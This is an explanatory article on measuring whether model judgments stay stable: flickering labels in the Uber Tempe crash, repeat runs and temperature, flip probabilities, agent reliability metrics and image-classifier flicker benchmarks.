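# Testing whether a model's judgments stay the same: flicker, risk scores and refusals

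## What it means for a judgment to be stable

Stability is the degree to which an AI model gives the same answer about a case when nothing relevant to the case has changed. A label that flickers from one video frame to the next is unstable, and so is a chatbot that refuses a request and then grants the same request a minute later. In one well-documented example, a test car of Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of March 18, 2018. An automated driving system was in control, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's records to work out how the system had classified the woman. The table condenses the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental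 Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several changes between vehicle and other | Changes between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
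| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane, fully in its way |

The changes mattered because the software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its label (a vehicle in a lane usually continues along the lane). Whenever the label changed, the software treated the object as new and ignored its earlier positions. If the new label was "other", the object had no goal either, so the software assumed it was standing still. The woman was crossing the road the whole time, but each time her label changed, the software predicted her path without any record of her movement. The system registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph. By then, avoiding her required harder braking than the design allowed, and the design also suppressed braking for one second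 after such an alarm, to guard against false alarms.

The death had other causes besides the flickering labels. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of operators. A steady label might not have prevented the death either. Whenever the system kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" long enough to build up some history, as it did at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact and at times between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds, it predicted that the woman would travel along the neighbouring lane. It had no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk. A stability test before the crash could have exposed the changing labels, but not that omission.

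### Judgments, scores and flips

A *judgment* is whatever a model outputs about a case. It can be a *score*, which is a number such as a 0.7 probability that a patient will need intensive care, or a *decision*, such as a label, an alert or a refusal. Many systems use a threshold to turn a score into a decision, for example by raising an alert when the score is above 0.5. A *flip* is a difference between two decisions that should have been the same. A *perturbation* is a small change to the input that should leave the correct judgment unchanged, such as a typo in a question or a one-pixel shift of an image.

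A model's scores and decisions can differ in how stable they are. With a threshold of 0.5, a change in score from 0.49 to 0.51 flips the decision, but a change from 0.55 to 0.95 does not. In *Temporal Stability in Predictive Process Monitoring*, Teinemaa, Dumas and colleagues (2017) studied models that forecast the outcome of a running business process. They point out that the number of flips depends on the chosen threshold. The further a score moves, the more thresholds it crosses, so anyone who may want to change the threshold later has a reason to keep the scores as well as the decisions.

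### Four comparisons

To test stability is to compare two judgments, and the choice of pair determines which source of instability comes to light.

| Comparison | What a difference points to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The same input, run again | Randomness in the model or in the machines that run it | A chatbot answers a question, then refuses the identical question. |
| A slightly altered input | Dependence on details that should not matter | A loan model rejects an application after someone corrects a typo in the street name. |
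| The same case at successive moments | Reaction to new data that carry no relevant evidence | A monitor raises an alarm, cancels it and raises it again while the patient's condition stays the same. |
| The same input, given to successive versions of a model | The effect of retraining or replacing the model | An updated fraud filter blocks a payment that the old filter let through. |

*Repeatability* is agreement between judgments of identical inputs under the same settings, and it is the simplest of these properties to test. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures repeatability separately from robustness to altered inputs in AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions. The paper takes this distinction from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people.

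Some answers change even when the input stays the same, so a test that alters inputs needs repeated runs of the unaltered inputs as a baseline. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for auditing language models that grade other models' answers. The tool first runs each unmodified item several times. In one audit, DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded 250 conversations on a ten-point scale, and the flip rate on unmodified items was 4.0%. The rate was 15.9% when the tool reordered the grading criteria without changing their content, so most of those flips came from the reordering rather than chance.

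Consistent verdicts on repeated runs are not evidence that a model will keep those verdicts when the items are altered. Hassell and colleagues also had Gemma 3 4B, a small model, choose the better of two answers to questions that required a web search. Its verdicts flipped only 0.3–0.4% of the time when the items were repeated unchanged, but 13.8–16.0% of the time after changes that preserved the meaning.

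*Temporal stability* is how little a model's judgment of one case changes over time when no relevant evidence has arrived. Teinemaa and colleagues give the example of a hospital that admits a patient to intensive care on a model's advice, moves the patient to standard care after one procedure and back after another, because the prediction changed each time. They distinguish this from what they call inter-run stability, which is whether several models trained with the same settings but different random numbers agree about a case. Inter-run stability is closer to comparing versions.

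The Tempe investigation also includes a comparison between software versions. After the crash, Uber changed its software so that an object kept its tracking history when its label changed. NTSB investigators asked how Uber's changes would have affected the crash, and Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a version from September 2018. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber reported that this version correctly classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The sensor data were the same, so the different result came from the software. But Uber had changed several things at once, and the replay cannot show which change was responsible. The replay also shows that when a new version makes a different decision, it may be correcting an error.

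### Temperature and seeds

Repeated runs of a language model differ mainly because its output is partly random. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. *Temperature* controls how random this draw is. At temperature *T*, the software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

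Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a reply begins with "Sure" with probability 0.8 and with "Sorry" with probability 0.2. At a temperature of 2 these become about 0.67 and 0.33, and at 0.5 about 0.94 and 0.06. Close to 0, "Sorry" practically disappears. NYU's *Effect of Temperature*, a guide for users of language models, gives the example of a model completing the sentence "The sun is shining and the sky is". At 0.1 the model will probably answer only "blue", while at 2.0 it may answer "a really peculiar shade of chartreuse today". A stability test run at a low temperature can therefore miss a minority answer that users will still see at a higher temperature.

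A *seed* is a number that fixes one random draw. In *Predictable outputs*, a documentation page from the language-model company Cohere, two requests for a random word with the seed 45 both return "onomatopoeia". Cohere warns that updates to the model may invalidate the seed, so a tester who thinks she is repeating a run may be comparing two versions of the model. Fixed seeds help with debugging, but they are a poor basis for measuring stability because repeating one draw doesn't show how often other draws would have come out differently.

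Setting the temperature to 0 does not always make a model's output repeatable. Cohere states that a temperature of 0 always gives the same output, but Anthropic has warned users of its own models that results are not fully deterministic even at that setting. Rabanser and colleagues mention floating-point arithmetic as one source of variation. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding can differ when the hardware adds the same numbers in a different order.

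Some recent models do not let testers change the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models reject any value other than the default. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message with the same restriction and names gpt-5-mini as the model to call without the setting. Testers cannot reduce randomness in such models by lowering the temperature, so they have to repeat the run and count how often the judgment changes.

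### The correct answer must not have changed

All four comparisons require the correct answer to be the same for both judgments. Suppose a hospital model puts a patient's risk of needing intensive care at 0.2 at noon. At one o'clock the laboratory reports a high level of lactate in the blood, which can be a sign that the tissues are short of oxygen, and the score rises to 0.7. The rise is a correct response to evidence, and a model that stayed at 0.2 would be more dangerous despite being more stable. If the score then drops to 0.3 at ten past one and returns to 0.7 at twenty past, with no new result or examination in between, those later changes are instability. Teinemaa and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a score stays at 0.5 for five events, rises to 0.9 when the sixth brings a relevant signal, and remains there. They count that series as rather stable.

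Identical inputs meet the condition almost automatically, except when the answer to a question depends on the date. With altered inputs, somebody has to check that the alteration is harmless, which is not always obvious. In the audit of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the planning software left out changes in the length of an answer, because the grading criteria rewarded depth and a longer answer might deserve a different grade. Hassell and colleagues use a separate model to check the rewritten items and discard those that fail, though they acknowledge that this model can also make mistakes. Successive moments are usually the hardest case, because new data arrive all the time and deciding which of them should move the score takes knowledge of the field.

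A tester can also check that a judgment changes when it should. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), the paper that introduced the CheckList method for testing language software, separates invariance tests, where the prediction should stay the same, from directional expectation tests, where it should change in a certain way. Neither needs a labelled correct answer, because both compare the model's outputs with one another. Directional tests can catch a model that is perfectly stable because it ignores its input.

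*One Perturbation Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a strict version for models that estimate speeds from images. The tester gives the model a physical quantity it needs to convert pixels into real distances, then multiplies that quantity by some factor. The reported speed should change by exactly the same factor. One such test can't distinguish a model that always reports the same number from one that otherwise reasons correctly but ignores that quantity, because both fail.

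### Attacks, calibration and accuracy

Stability under ordinary perturbations differs from *adversarial robustness*, which is resistance to inputs that someone has designed to fool the model. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, write the two properties as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[P\big(f(\varepsilon(x)) = f(x)\big)\right] \quad\text{and}\quad \min_{\|\delta\|<b} P\big(f(x+\delta) = y\big).$$

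Here *f*(*x*) is the model's label for an image *x*, and *y* is the correct label. The left-hand formula compares the model's label with its own earlier answer, averaging over many ordinary perturbations ε, such as changes in brightness. The right-hand formula compares the model's label with the correct one under δ, the most damaging change available within a small budget *b*. A model can keep its label under nearly every change of lighting and still fail on one carefully computed pattern of pixels, so a good stability result doesn't show that the model can withstand attacks.

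*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In the definition that Rabanser and colleagues use, a system that is 80% confident should succeed 80% of the time. If one patient in ten needs intensive care, a model that gives every patient a score of 0.1 is calibrated and perfectly stable, but its scores don't help identify which patients need that care. A calibrated model can also be unstable. For example, a model might score patients by age on some runs and by blood results on others, at random. Even if both methods are well calibrated, the same patient could get 0.1 on one run and 0.6 on the next.

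*Accuracy* is the share of judgments that are correct. Where a case has only one correct decision, every flip involves at least one error, but a model that never flips may still be making the same error every time. In the ten-point grading task of Hassell and colleagues, Gemma 3 4B was the steadiest of three models after harmless changes, with flip rates of 2.4–2.8% against 11.7–12.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It was also the least accurate. When the tool had deliberately made an item worse, Gemma lowered its grade in only 47.4–53.0% of cases, compared with 65.4–68.9% for DeepSeek. Gemma may be steady partly because it is insensitive to changes. On a set of mathematics problems, DeepSeek was both the most accurate and the steadiest after harmless changes.

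Accuracy figures also don't show how errors are distributed. One agent may fail on the same tenth of its tasks every time, while another fails at random on a tenth of its attempts at any task. Rabanser and colleagues observe that accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two.

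## Deciding whether an average score is enough

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and its usual result is a single number, the model's accuracy. The argument that this number is not enough has three premises:

1. Two models with the same average score can fail in different patterns, one on fixed cases and the other at random.
2. The models that people use do differ in this way.
3. The pattern affects how much harm the failures do, or what anyone can do about them.

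If all three are true, someone who compares only averages may pick the wrong model for the job. A short calculation shows that different patterns are possible, and repeated tests of current models give good evidence that they occur. Most of the disagreement is about whether the pattern matters, which depends on what the model is for.

### Two models that fail 1% of the time

The *failure rate* on a prompt is the probability that the model's output is wrong or unsafe on a given run. Suppose two models each answer the same 1,000 prompts. Model A always fails on the same 10 prompts and never on the others. Model B fails on every prompt with probability 0.01, independently each time. The expected number of failures in one run through the prompts is 10 for both models. A's count is always 10 and B's is usually between 4 and 16, so a tester who sees 10 failures in a single run can't tell which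 model produced them.

More runs distinguish the two models. After 100 runs, A has still failed on only 10 prompts, or 1%. B has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of passing all 100 runs of a given prompt, so it has failed at least once on about 63% of prompts. Both models have failed about 1,000 times in 100,000 answers, but B's failures are spread over about 630 prompts instead of 10.

The split between fixed and random failures has a simple mathematical form. Let *p* be the failure rate on one prompt and *m* the average of *p* over all prompts. If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, the variance of a single result on a randomly chosen prompt is *m*(1 − *m*), and it has two parts:

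$$m(1-m) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}_{\text{within prompts}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p)}_{\text{between prompts}}$$

The within-prompt part comes from results that change when the same prompt is run again. The between-prompt part comes from some prompts being harder for the model than others. The equation holds because the first part equals *m* − E[*p*²] and the second equals E[*p*²] − *m*², which add up to *m* − *m*². This total depends only on the average, so the split cannot be worked out from pass-or-fail results with one run per prompt. *Brittlebench* (2026) divides the total further, with a separate part for changes in a prompt's wording.

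Two independent runs of a prompt disagree if one fails and the other succeeds. This can happen in two orders, each with probability *p*(1 − *p*), so the *pairwise flip probability* is 2*p*(1 − *p*). Averaged over prompts, it is twice the within-prompt variance, so two runs of each prompt are enough for a first estimate of that variance.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 1% | 1% |
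| Variance within prompts | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Variance between prompts | 0.0099 | 0 |
| Pairwise flip probability | 0 | 1.98% |
| Prompts with a failure in 5 runs | 1% | 4.9% |
| Prompts with a failure in 100 runs | 1% | 63.4% |

The flip probability does not depend on the number of runs, *N*. The *any-flip share*, the share of cases that receive at least two different decisions in *N* runs, tends to grow with *N*. For B it is about 4.9% after 5 runs and 63% after 100, so it can't be interpreted unless the tester also reports *N*.

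The average failure rate, *m*, also limits how unstable a model can be. Neither part of the variance can be negative, so the average flip probability cannot exceed 2*m*(1 − *m*). A model with a 1% failure rate can flip between two runs on at most about 2% of prompts.

### How real failures are distributed

Real models fall between A and B. *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate buttons, sliders and other parts of a computer interface, ran GPT-5 mini twice on the same 278 tasks. The pass rate was 52.5% both times, but 17.3% of the tasks changed result, half from pass to fail and half from fail to pass. That share would have been about 50% if the failures were entirely random and zero if they were entirely fixed. By the formula above, roughly a third of the variance was within tasks.

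An average score can stay steady even when many individual results change between runs. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated a test of the coding model GLM-5.1 five times. The overall quality index averaged 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94. But of 32 combinations of task and simulated user, 15 passed a formal check every time, one failed every time, and the other 16 gave mixed results.

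Newer models show the same pattern. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran each of five models five times on 50 long professional tasks. Depending on the model, 18–46% of the tasks changed category (pass, partial or fail) between runs, but the upward and downward changes nearly cancelled out in the average. In a larger set of 87 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them, so differences between runs made up 22% of the total variance. It passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 of them every time. On a second benchmark, of command-line tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 was first recorded as passing 43 tasks, but 21 of those passes were not repeated in all five runs.

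These estimates are also unstable. Sonnet's result varied on 25.3% of 87 tasks in one series of runs, but on 46.0% of 50 tasks taken from those 87 in another series with the same configuration. Sediqin and colleagues calculate that a random draw of 50 would have contained about 13 varying tasks, rather than the 23 observed. Their highest figure, 46%, may therefore overstate Sonnet's instability.

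Current models do not answer every question at random. Fixed differences between tasks often account for more of the variation in scores than differences between repeated runs do. In *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), scores from five runs of the configuration Astra Max on 29 scientific tasks varied more between tasks than between runs.

Some measures exaggerate the instability of weaker models. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) takes the tasks that an agent solved at least once in three runs and reports the share that it did not solve every time, which was 46.8% for Claude Opus 4.5, 48.9% for GPT-5.1 and 100% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper concludes that unreliability is concentrated in weaker models, but part of the difference arises because less accurate agents score higher on this measure even when their failures are equally random. An agent with a 90% chance of solving each task on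 any run would score 27%, while an agent with a 30% chance would score 96%. A separate stability test should avoid mixing stability with accuracy in this way.

### Reliability as something separate from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures of agent reliability so that they would not rise automatically with accuracy. Their framework has four dimensions and twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Question | What the metrics compare |
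|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way on repeated attempts? | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, and cost or time |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Success with faulty tools, altered data formats or reworded instructions, relative to normal success |
| Predictability | Does its confidence indicate when it will fail? | Stated confidence and actual success, in three ways |
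| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | The share of tasks without violations, and the severity of violations |

*Outcome consistency* is the metric closest to the two-model example. If p̂ₜ is the observed success rate on task *t* and there are *T* tasks, then

$$\text{outcome consistency}=\frac{(2\hat p_1-1)^2+\dots+(2\hat p_T-1)^2}{T}.$$

A task scores 1 if every run has the same outcome and 0 if half the runs succeed. The preprint used a different formula, which gave 0 to any task whose runs didn't all have the same outcome. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, four readers independently noticed the error, and the final version corrects it. The old and new scores therefore can't be compared. *New Paper*, an essay on the preprint by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, gave a range of 30–75% for outcome consistency, whereas the corrected scores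 run from 0.55 to 0.87.

Since (2*p* − 1)² equals 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), outcome consistency is one minus twice the average pairwise flip probability. Model A scores 1 and model B scores 0.98², or 0.96. On a scale from 0 to 1, B is only 0.04 below A, even though it fails at least once in 100 runs on 63% of its prompts. No model with an average failure rate of 1% can score below 0.96, so rare failures barely affect the metric. A tester who cares about them could instead divide the flip probability by its maximum, 2*m*(1 − *m*), which gives 0% for A and 100% for B.

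The metric works better where agents fail often, as they did in this study. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA, which has 165 tasks that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They kept only the 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks that had no known errors. They ran every task five times, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it. Outcomes still varied, as they did at temperature zero in *ReasonBENCH* (2025).

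The main finding is that reliability has improved more slowly than capability. Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Some dimensions of reliability improved more than others. Newer models stated their confidence more accurately and broke fewer rules, but their outcome consistency remained low. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. The least accurate agent in the tracker, at 16.7%, had an outcome consistency of 0.80, because an agent that nearly always fails also produces consistent outcomes.

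The significance of the lag is less clear. Accuracy and the reliability index are on different scales, and some components of the index, such as robustness to tool faults, were already near their maximum, so a flatter line for reliability doesn't by itself mean slower progress. Rabanser and colleagues concede that their choice of metrics is partly subjective and that reliability may still be improving fast even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. A straight-line projection of their early results would reach perfect reliability in three years, although they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the one before. The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, but it does show that accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring consistency. Similarly, the stability of object detectors does not track their accuracy.

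### When only the average matters

Suppose each person uses a model once, on a prompt drawn from the same mix as the test, and every failure does the same harm. The expected harm is then the number of uses times the average failure rate times the harm per failure. With a million uses, A and B both cause about 10,000 failures. Their stability doesn't affect that figure, so an organisation in this position would do better to spend its testing budget on more prompts.

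This objection shows that instability doesn't always matter, but it relies on the strong assumption that the test has the same mix of prompts as real traffic. When a model always fails on the same prompts, its average score is more sensitive to errors in that mix. If A's ten bad prompts make up 5% of real traffic instead of 1%, A will fail five times as often as it did on the test, while B will still fail 1% of the time.

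For some uses, variation does little harm or even helps. A programmer who reviews each suggestion from a coding assistant can discard the bad ones, and a brainstorming assistant would be of little use if it produced the same ideas every time. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend stricter reliability requirements for agents that act without human review.

### Why zero flips is unattainable

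Any decision rule that does not treat every case the same must give different answers to some pair of nearly identical cases. Suppose a lending model approves an applicant with an income of £60,000 and rejects an otherwise identical applicant with £10,000. If we lower the first income one pound at a time, the decision has to change at some step, so two applicants whose incomes differ by a pound get different answers. The same reasoning applies to text, because a chain of single-character edits connects any two prompts. If a chatbot answers one prompt and refuses the other, at least one edit along the chain changes its decision.

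Only a model that gives everyone the same answer can therefore avoid every flip under small changes. This doesn't excuse all flips. The lending model has to draw a line somewhere on income, but its decision doesn't need to depend on how the applicant spells "Street". Flips on identical inputs aren't excused either, because a fixed rule always gives the same answer to the same input, even right beside the line.

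Random variation changes more judgments when scores are close to the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a model's score for a case varies between runs, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02. A case with an average score of 0.51 will fall below the threshold in about 31% of runs, so the probability that two runs disagree (the pairwise flip probability) is about 43%. A case with the same noise but an average of 0.60 will practically never flip. A test set full of borderline cases will make any model look unstable, so flip rates for two models are comparable only if both judged the same cases.

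### Why unstable errors can be easier to correct

A random error has one great advantage, which is that other runs can outvote it. If a model fails on a prompt with probability *p* in each of three independent runs, the majority is wrong when two or three runs fail:

$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3 = 3p^2-2p^3.$$

Taking the majority vote of three independent runs reduces a 10% error rate to 2.8%. It reduces model B's error rate from 1% to 0.03%, but requires three times as many runs. Model A still fails on the same ten prompts because all three votes are wrong.

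*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) makes a related distinction by splitting error into squared bias, which comes from a tendency to give a particular wrong answer, and variance, which comes from inconsistency. Failures that come mostly from bias look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, while those that come mostly from variance resemble industrial accidents. If failures count as 1 and successes as 0, variance accounts for none of A's error and 99% of B's.

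Some errors recur on every run and others don't, so voting usually helps less than the formula suggests. If a model always fails on 5% of prompts and fails about 5.3% of the time on the rest, its average failure rate is 10%, but a vote of three reduces it only to 5.8%. *CausalDS* (2026) reports three runs each of twelve models on problems about cause and effect. A data-science error recurred in all three runs in about half the cases, and a reasoning error in about a third. No vote among those runs could have corrected these recurring errors. Voting also raises the failure rate on any prompt where the model is usually wrong, for example from 60% to 65%.

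Using several agents does not remove the difficulty if they all run on the same model. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) warn in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that such agents tend to fail together, so their failure rates should not be multiplied as if they were independent. Voting also has to happen before the model acts, because outvoting a run that has already deleted a database does not restore the data.

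Rabanser and colleagues take nearly the opposite view: they consider an agent that always fails on the same tasks easier to manage, because people can take over those tasks. Which view is right depends on whether model A's operator can recognise the ten bad prompts in advance. If so, the operator can use A for the other 990 without errors. Otherwise, B with voting is far safer. An agent's own confidence may not help to find the bad cases. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at separating tasks they had solved from tasks they had failed. Either way, the operator needs repeated runs to find out which kind of error the model makes, so even an operator who prefers random errors has a reason to measure stability.

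### When a separate test pays

Repeated attempts are the clearest case. Random failures are worse when a single failure can do harm. Someone who wants instructions for a dangerous act can ask again after each refusal, and with five attempts at each of the 1,000 prompts will succeed on 1% of them with A and 4.9% with B. Some safety tests therefore sample the same request many times. Random failures are less of a problem when the user needs only one success, as when a programmer sees that a program has crashed and asks again. Both attempts fail in 0.01% of cases with B, compared with 1% with A.

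Two common measures correspond to these situations. *Pass@k* is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts, and *pass^k* is the share that it solves every time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats pass^k over all the runs as a direct measure of reliability. But a task counts against pass^k whether the model failed once or every time. For this reason, *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about patient records, also reports the share of cases in which all attempts reach the same verdict, right or wrong, which equals one minus the any-flip share.

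A separate test is also worthwhile when decisions build on earlier ones and return to the same case. If an agent has to make the same judgment at each of 50 steps, A has a 1% chance of getting it wrong at least once and B has a 40% chance. B may also contradict itself, for example by treating a file as disposable at one step and relying on it at a later one. The usual argument for testing separately is that a 1% failure rate per step gives a 50-step task a 40% chance of at least one failure, but this is equally true of A and B if each step involves a different, randomly chosen prompt.

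With few test samples, the split determines how to spend the budget. If a tester draws *n* prompts at random from a large population and runs each one *K* times, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{n}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{nK}.$$

Extra runs reduce only the second term. Suppose a tester can use only 100 of the 1,000 prompts. One run has about a 35% chance of showing no failures for A and about a 37% chance for B. Running the same 100 prompts ten times will almost certainly reveal failures in B, but the chance of missing A's failures stays at about 35% unless the tester adds new prompts.

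This noise is most noticeable on small benchmarks. *Jais 3* (2026), which presents a set of Arabic-centred models, reports three runs of each benchmark, and almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point. The largest variation, an average standard deviation of 3.1 points, was on a benchmark with only 100 questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two models that each solve about half of the problems must differ by about 11 points for the difference in their overall scores to be statistically significant. If the tester compares the models problem by problem and averages over repeated answers, a difference of 2–4 points is enough. Wang found that in such paired comparisons the variation between runs is usually larger than the variation from the choice of questions, so repeating the runs is often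 worthwhile.

Finally, some organisations have a duty to treat like cases alike. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline's agent that approves a refund in three out of five attempts at the same request. A customer who is refused has a grievance even if the agent's overall accuracy is high. The customer would still have a grievance if the airline's policy permitted either answer, although the refusal would not lower the agent's accuracy score. When ten journalists asked New York City's chatbot for business owners the same question, it gave them different answers, all of which were wrong.

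## Measuring flicker in image labels

An image classifier gives a whole picture one label, such as "toucan" or "bicycle". On video it labels many frames a second, and the label often changes between frames that look the same to a person. Two tests from 2019 measure this flicker. ImageNet-P counts label changes along sequences of artificially altered images, without checking whether the labels are correct. Worst-neighbour accuracy uses frames from real video and gives credit for a scene only if the classifier correctly labels every frame in a set of neighbouring frames.

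### Flip probability on synthetic sequences

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-P from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They turned photographs into sequences of more than 30 frames, using ten perturbations: two kinds of noise, two kinds of blur, snow, brightness, translation, rotation, tilt and scale. In a translation sequence, the picture slides sideways by one pixel per frame.

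The tester runs the classifier *f* on every frame and checks whether each label matches the one before. For *m* sequences of *n* frames with perturbation *p*, the flip probability is

$$FP_p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{F_i}{n-1}.$$

Here $F_i$ is the number of frames in sequence *i* whose label differs from the previous frame's. Each sequence of *n* frames has *n* − 1 pairs of adjacent frames, so a classifier whose label changes three times in every 31-frame sequence scores 3/30, or 10%.

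Hendrycks and Dietterich measure flicker differently in noise sequences. In the other sequences, each frame is a slightly altered copy of the previous one, but in a noise sequence, every frame after the first is a new noisy copy of the clean first frame. The order of these copies is arbitrary, so they compare each copy with the first frame instead of the previous one.

The choice of comparison affects the measured flip probability. Suppose a classifier labels the clean image "toucan" and each noisy copy "pelican" with probability 0.1, independently. Comparing the copies with the clean image gives a flip probability of 10%, while comparing them with each other gives 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. If all 30 copies are labeled "pelican", comparing them with the clean image gives 100%, but comparing adjacent frames gives only 3.3%. Adjacent comparisons also understate lasting changes in rotation sequences.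 If a label changes halfway through and never changes back, they count one flip in 30, even though half the frames have a different label from the original.

Some perturbations cause many more flips than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each flip probability by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012. The average of the ten ratios is the mean flip rate. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, widely used at the time, scored 58.0. The table shows five of the ten perturbations, and its last column is the product of the two before it.

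| Perturbation | AlexNet's flip probability | ResNet-50 relative to AlexNet | ResNet-50's flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise (grain from the randomness of light) | 30.1% | 58% | 17.4% |
| Scale | 23.5% | 48% | 11.3% |
| Translation | 11.0% | 44% | 4.8% |
| Zoom blur | 5.9% | 72% | 4.3% |
| Brightness | 4.9% | 62% | 3.0% |

The mean flip rate gives all ten perturbations equal weight. A model that halves its brightness flips improves its score as much as one that halves its shot-noise flips, although AlexNet's shot-noise flips are six times as common as its brightness flips. Someone choosing a classifier for a particular camera will learn more from the absolute flip probabilities for the changes that camera produces.

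Flip probability doesn't measure accuracy, so a classifier that labels every picture "dog" has a flip probability of zero. It also doesn't count changes below the top label. For products that show users several suggestions, Hendrycks and Dietterich propose the top-5 distance, which measures changes among the five most probable labels. The two measures can rank networks differently. With batch normalisation, a common training technique, the network VGG-19 had a slightly better mean flip rate (65.1 instead of 66.9) but a slightly worse top-5 distance (80.5 instead of 78.6).

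### Worst-neighbour accuracy on real video

Synthetic sequences contain only the changes that somebody thought to program. *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (Shankar, Dave and colleagues, 2019) used real video instead. The researchers picked one random frame, the anchor, from each video in two existing collections, and took up to ten frames on each side of it as neighbours.

Adjacent frames are not always similar, because objects move and images blur. Four expert reviewers therefore checked 71,660 pairs, each containing an anchor frame and a neighbouring frame. They viewed one pair at a time, since people can miss large changes when they watch a whole series. They marked a pair as dissimilar if the motion or the change in background or blur was significant, or if a distinctive feature, such as a dog's face, appeared in only one frame. They then reviewed all the doubtful pairs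 together and kept only those that a strict majority considered similar.

The reviewers rejected about 19% of the pairs. The remaining 3,139 sets of similar frames, with 57,897 images in total, make up the test sets ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. The reviewers also added missing labels to 41% of the accepted anchors in YTBB-Robust. Without those labels, a classifier that correctly named a second object would have counted as wrong.

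The measure is called pm-*k*, for "plus or minus *k* frames". If *aᵢ* is an anchor with the correct label *yᵢ*, and *Nₖ*(*aᵢ*) is its set of similar neighbours, then for *N* anchors

$$\text{acc}_{\text{pm-}k} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{b\in N_k(a_i)} \mathbb{1}\big(f(b)=y_i\big).$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the label *f*(*b*) of neighbour *b* is correct and 0 otherwise, so one mislabelled neighbour reduces the score for the whole set to zero. The drop due to flicker is the ordinary accuracy on the anchors minus this worst-neighbour accuracy.

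Shankar and colleagues tested 45 classifiers and reported median accuracy drops of 16 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 10 points on YTBB-Robust. The 10-point figure looks too low, because most models in their full YTBB-Robust results lost 13–18 points. The most accurate network, a ResNet-152 with extra training on video frames, fell from 84.8% to 70.2% on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and from 92.9% to 84.7% on YTBB-Robust.

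The human review removed only a small part of the drop. For the same ResNet-152, the drop fell from 16.2 to 14.6 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and from 10.0 to 8.2 on YTBB-Robust. (These figures come from the accuracies in the paper, which misprints the drops after review as 14.4 and 8.9.) Real differences between frames therefore explain some of the errors, but most remained when the frames were similar. Video compression does not explain the errors well either. In a later version of the paper, Shankar and colleagues left out each type of compressed frame in turn, and the drop on ImageNet-Vid-Robust was still at least 10.2 points.

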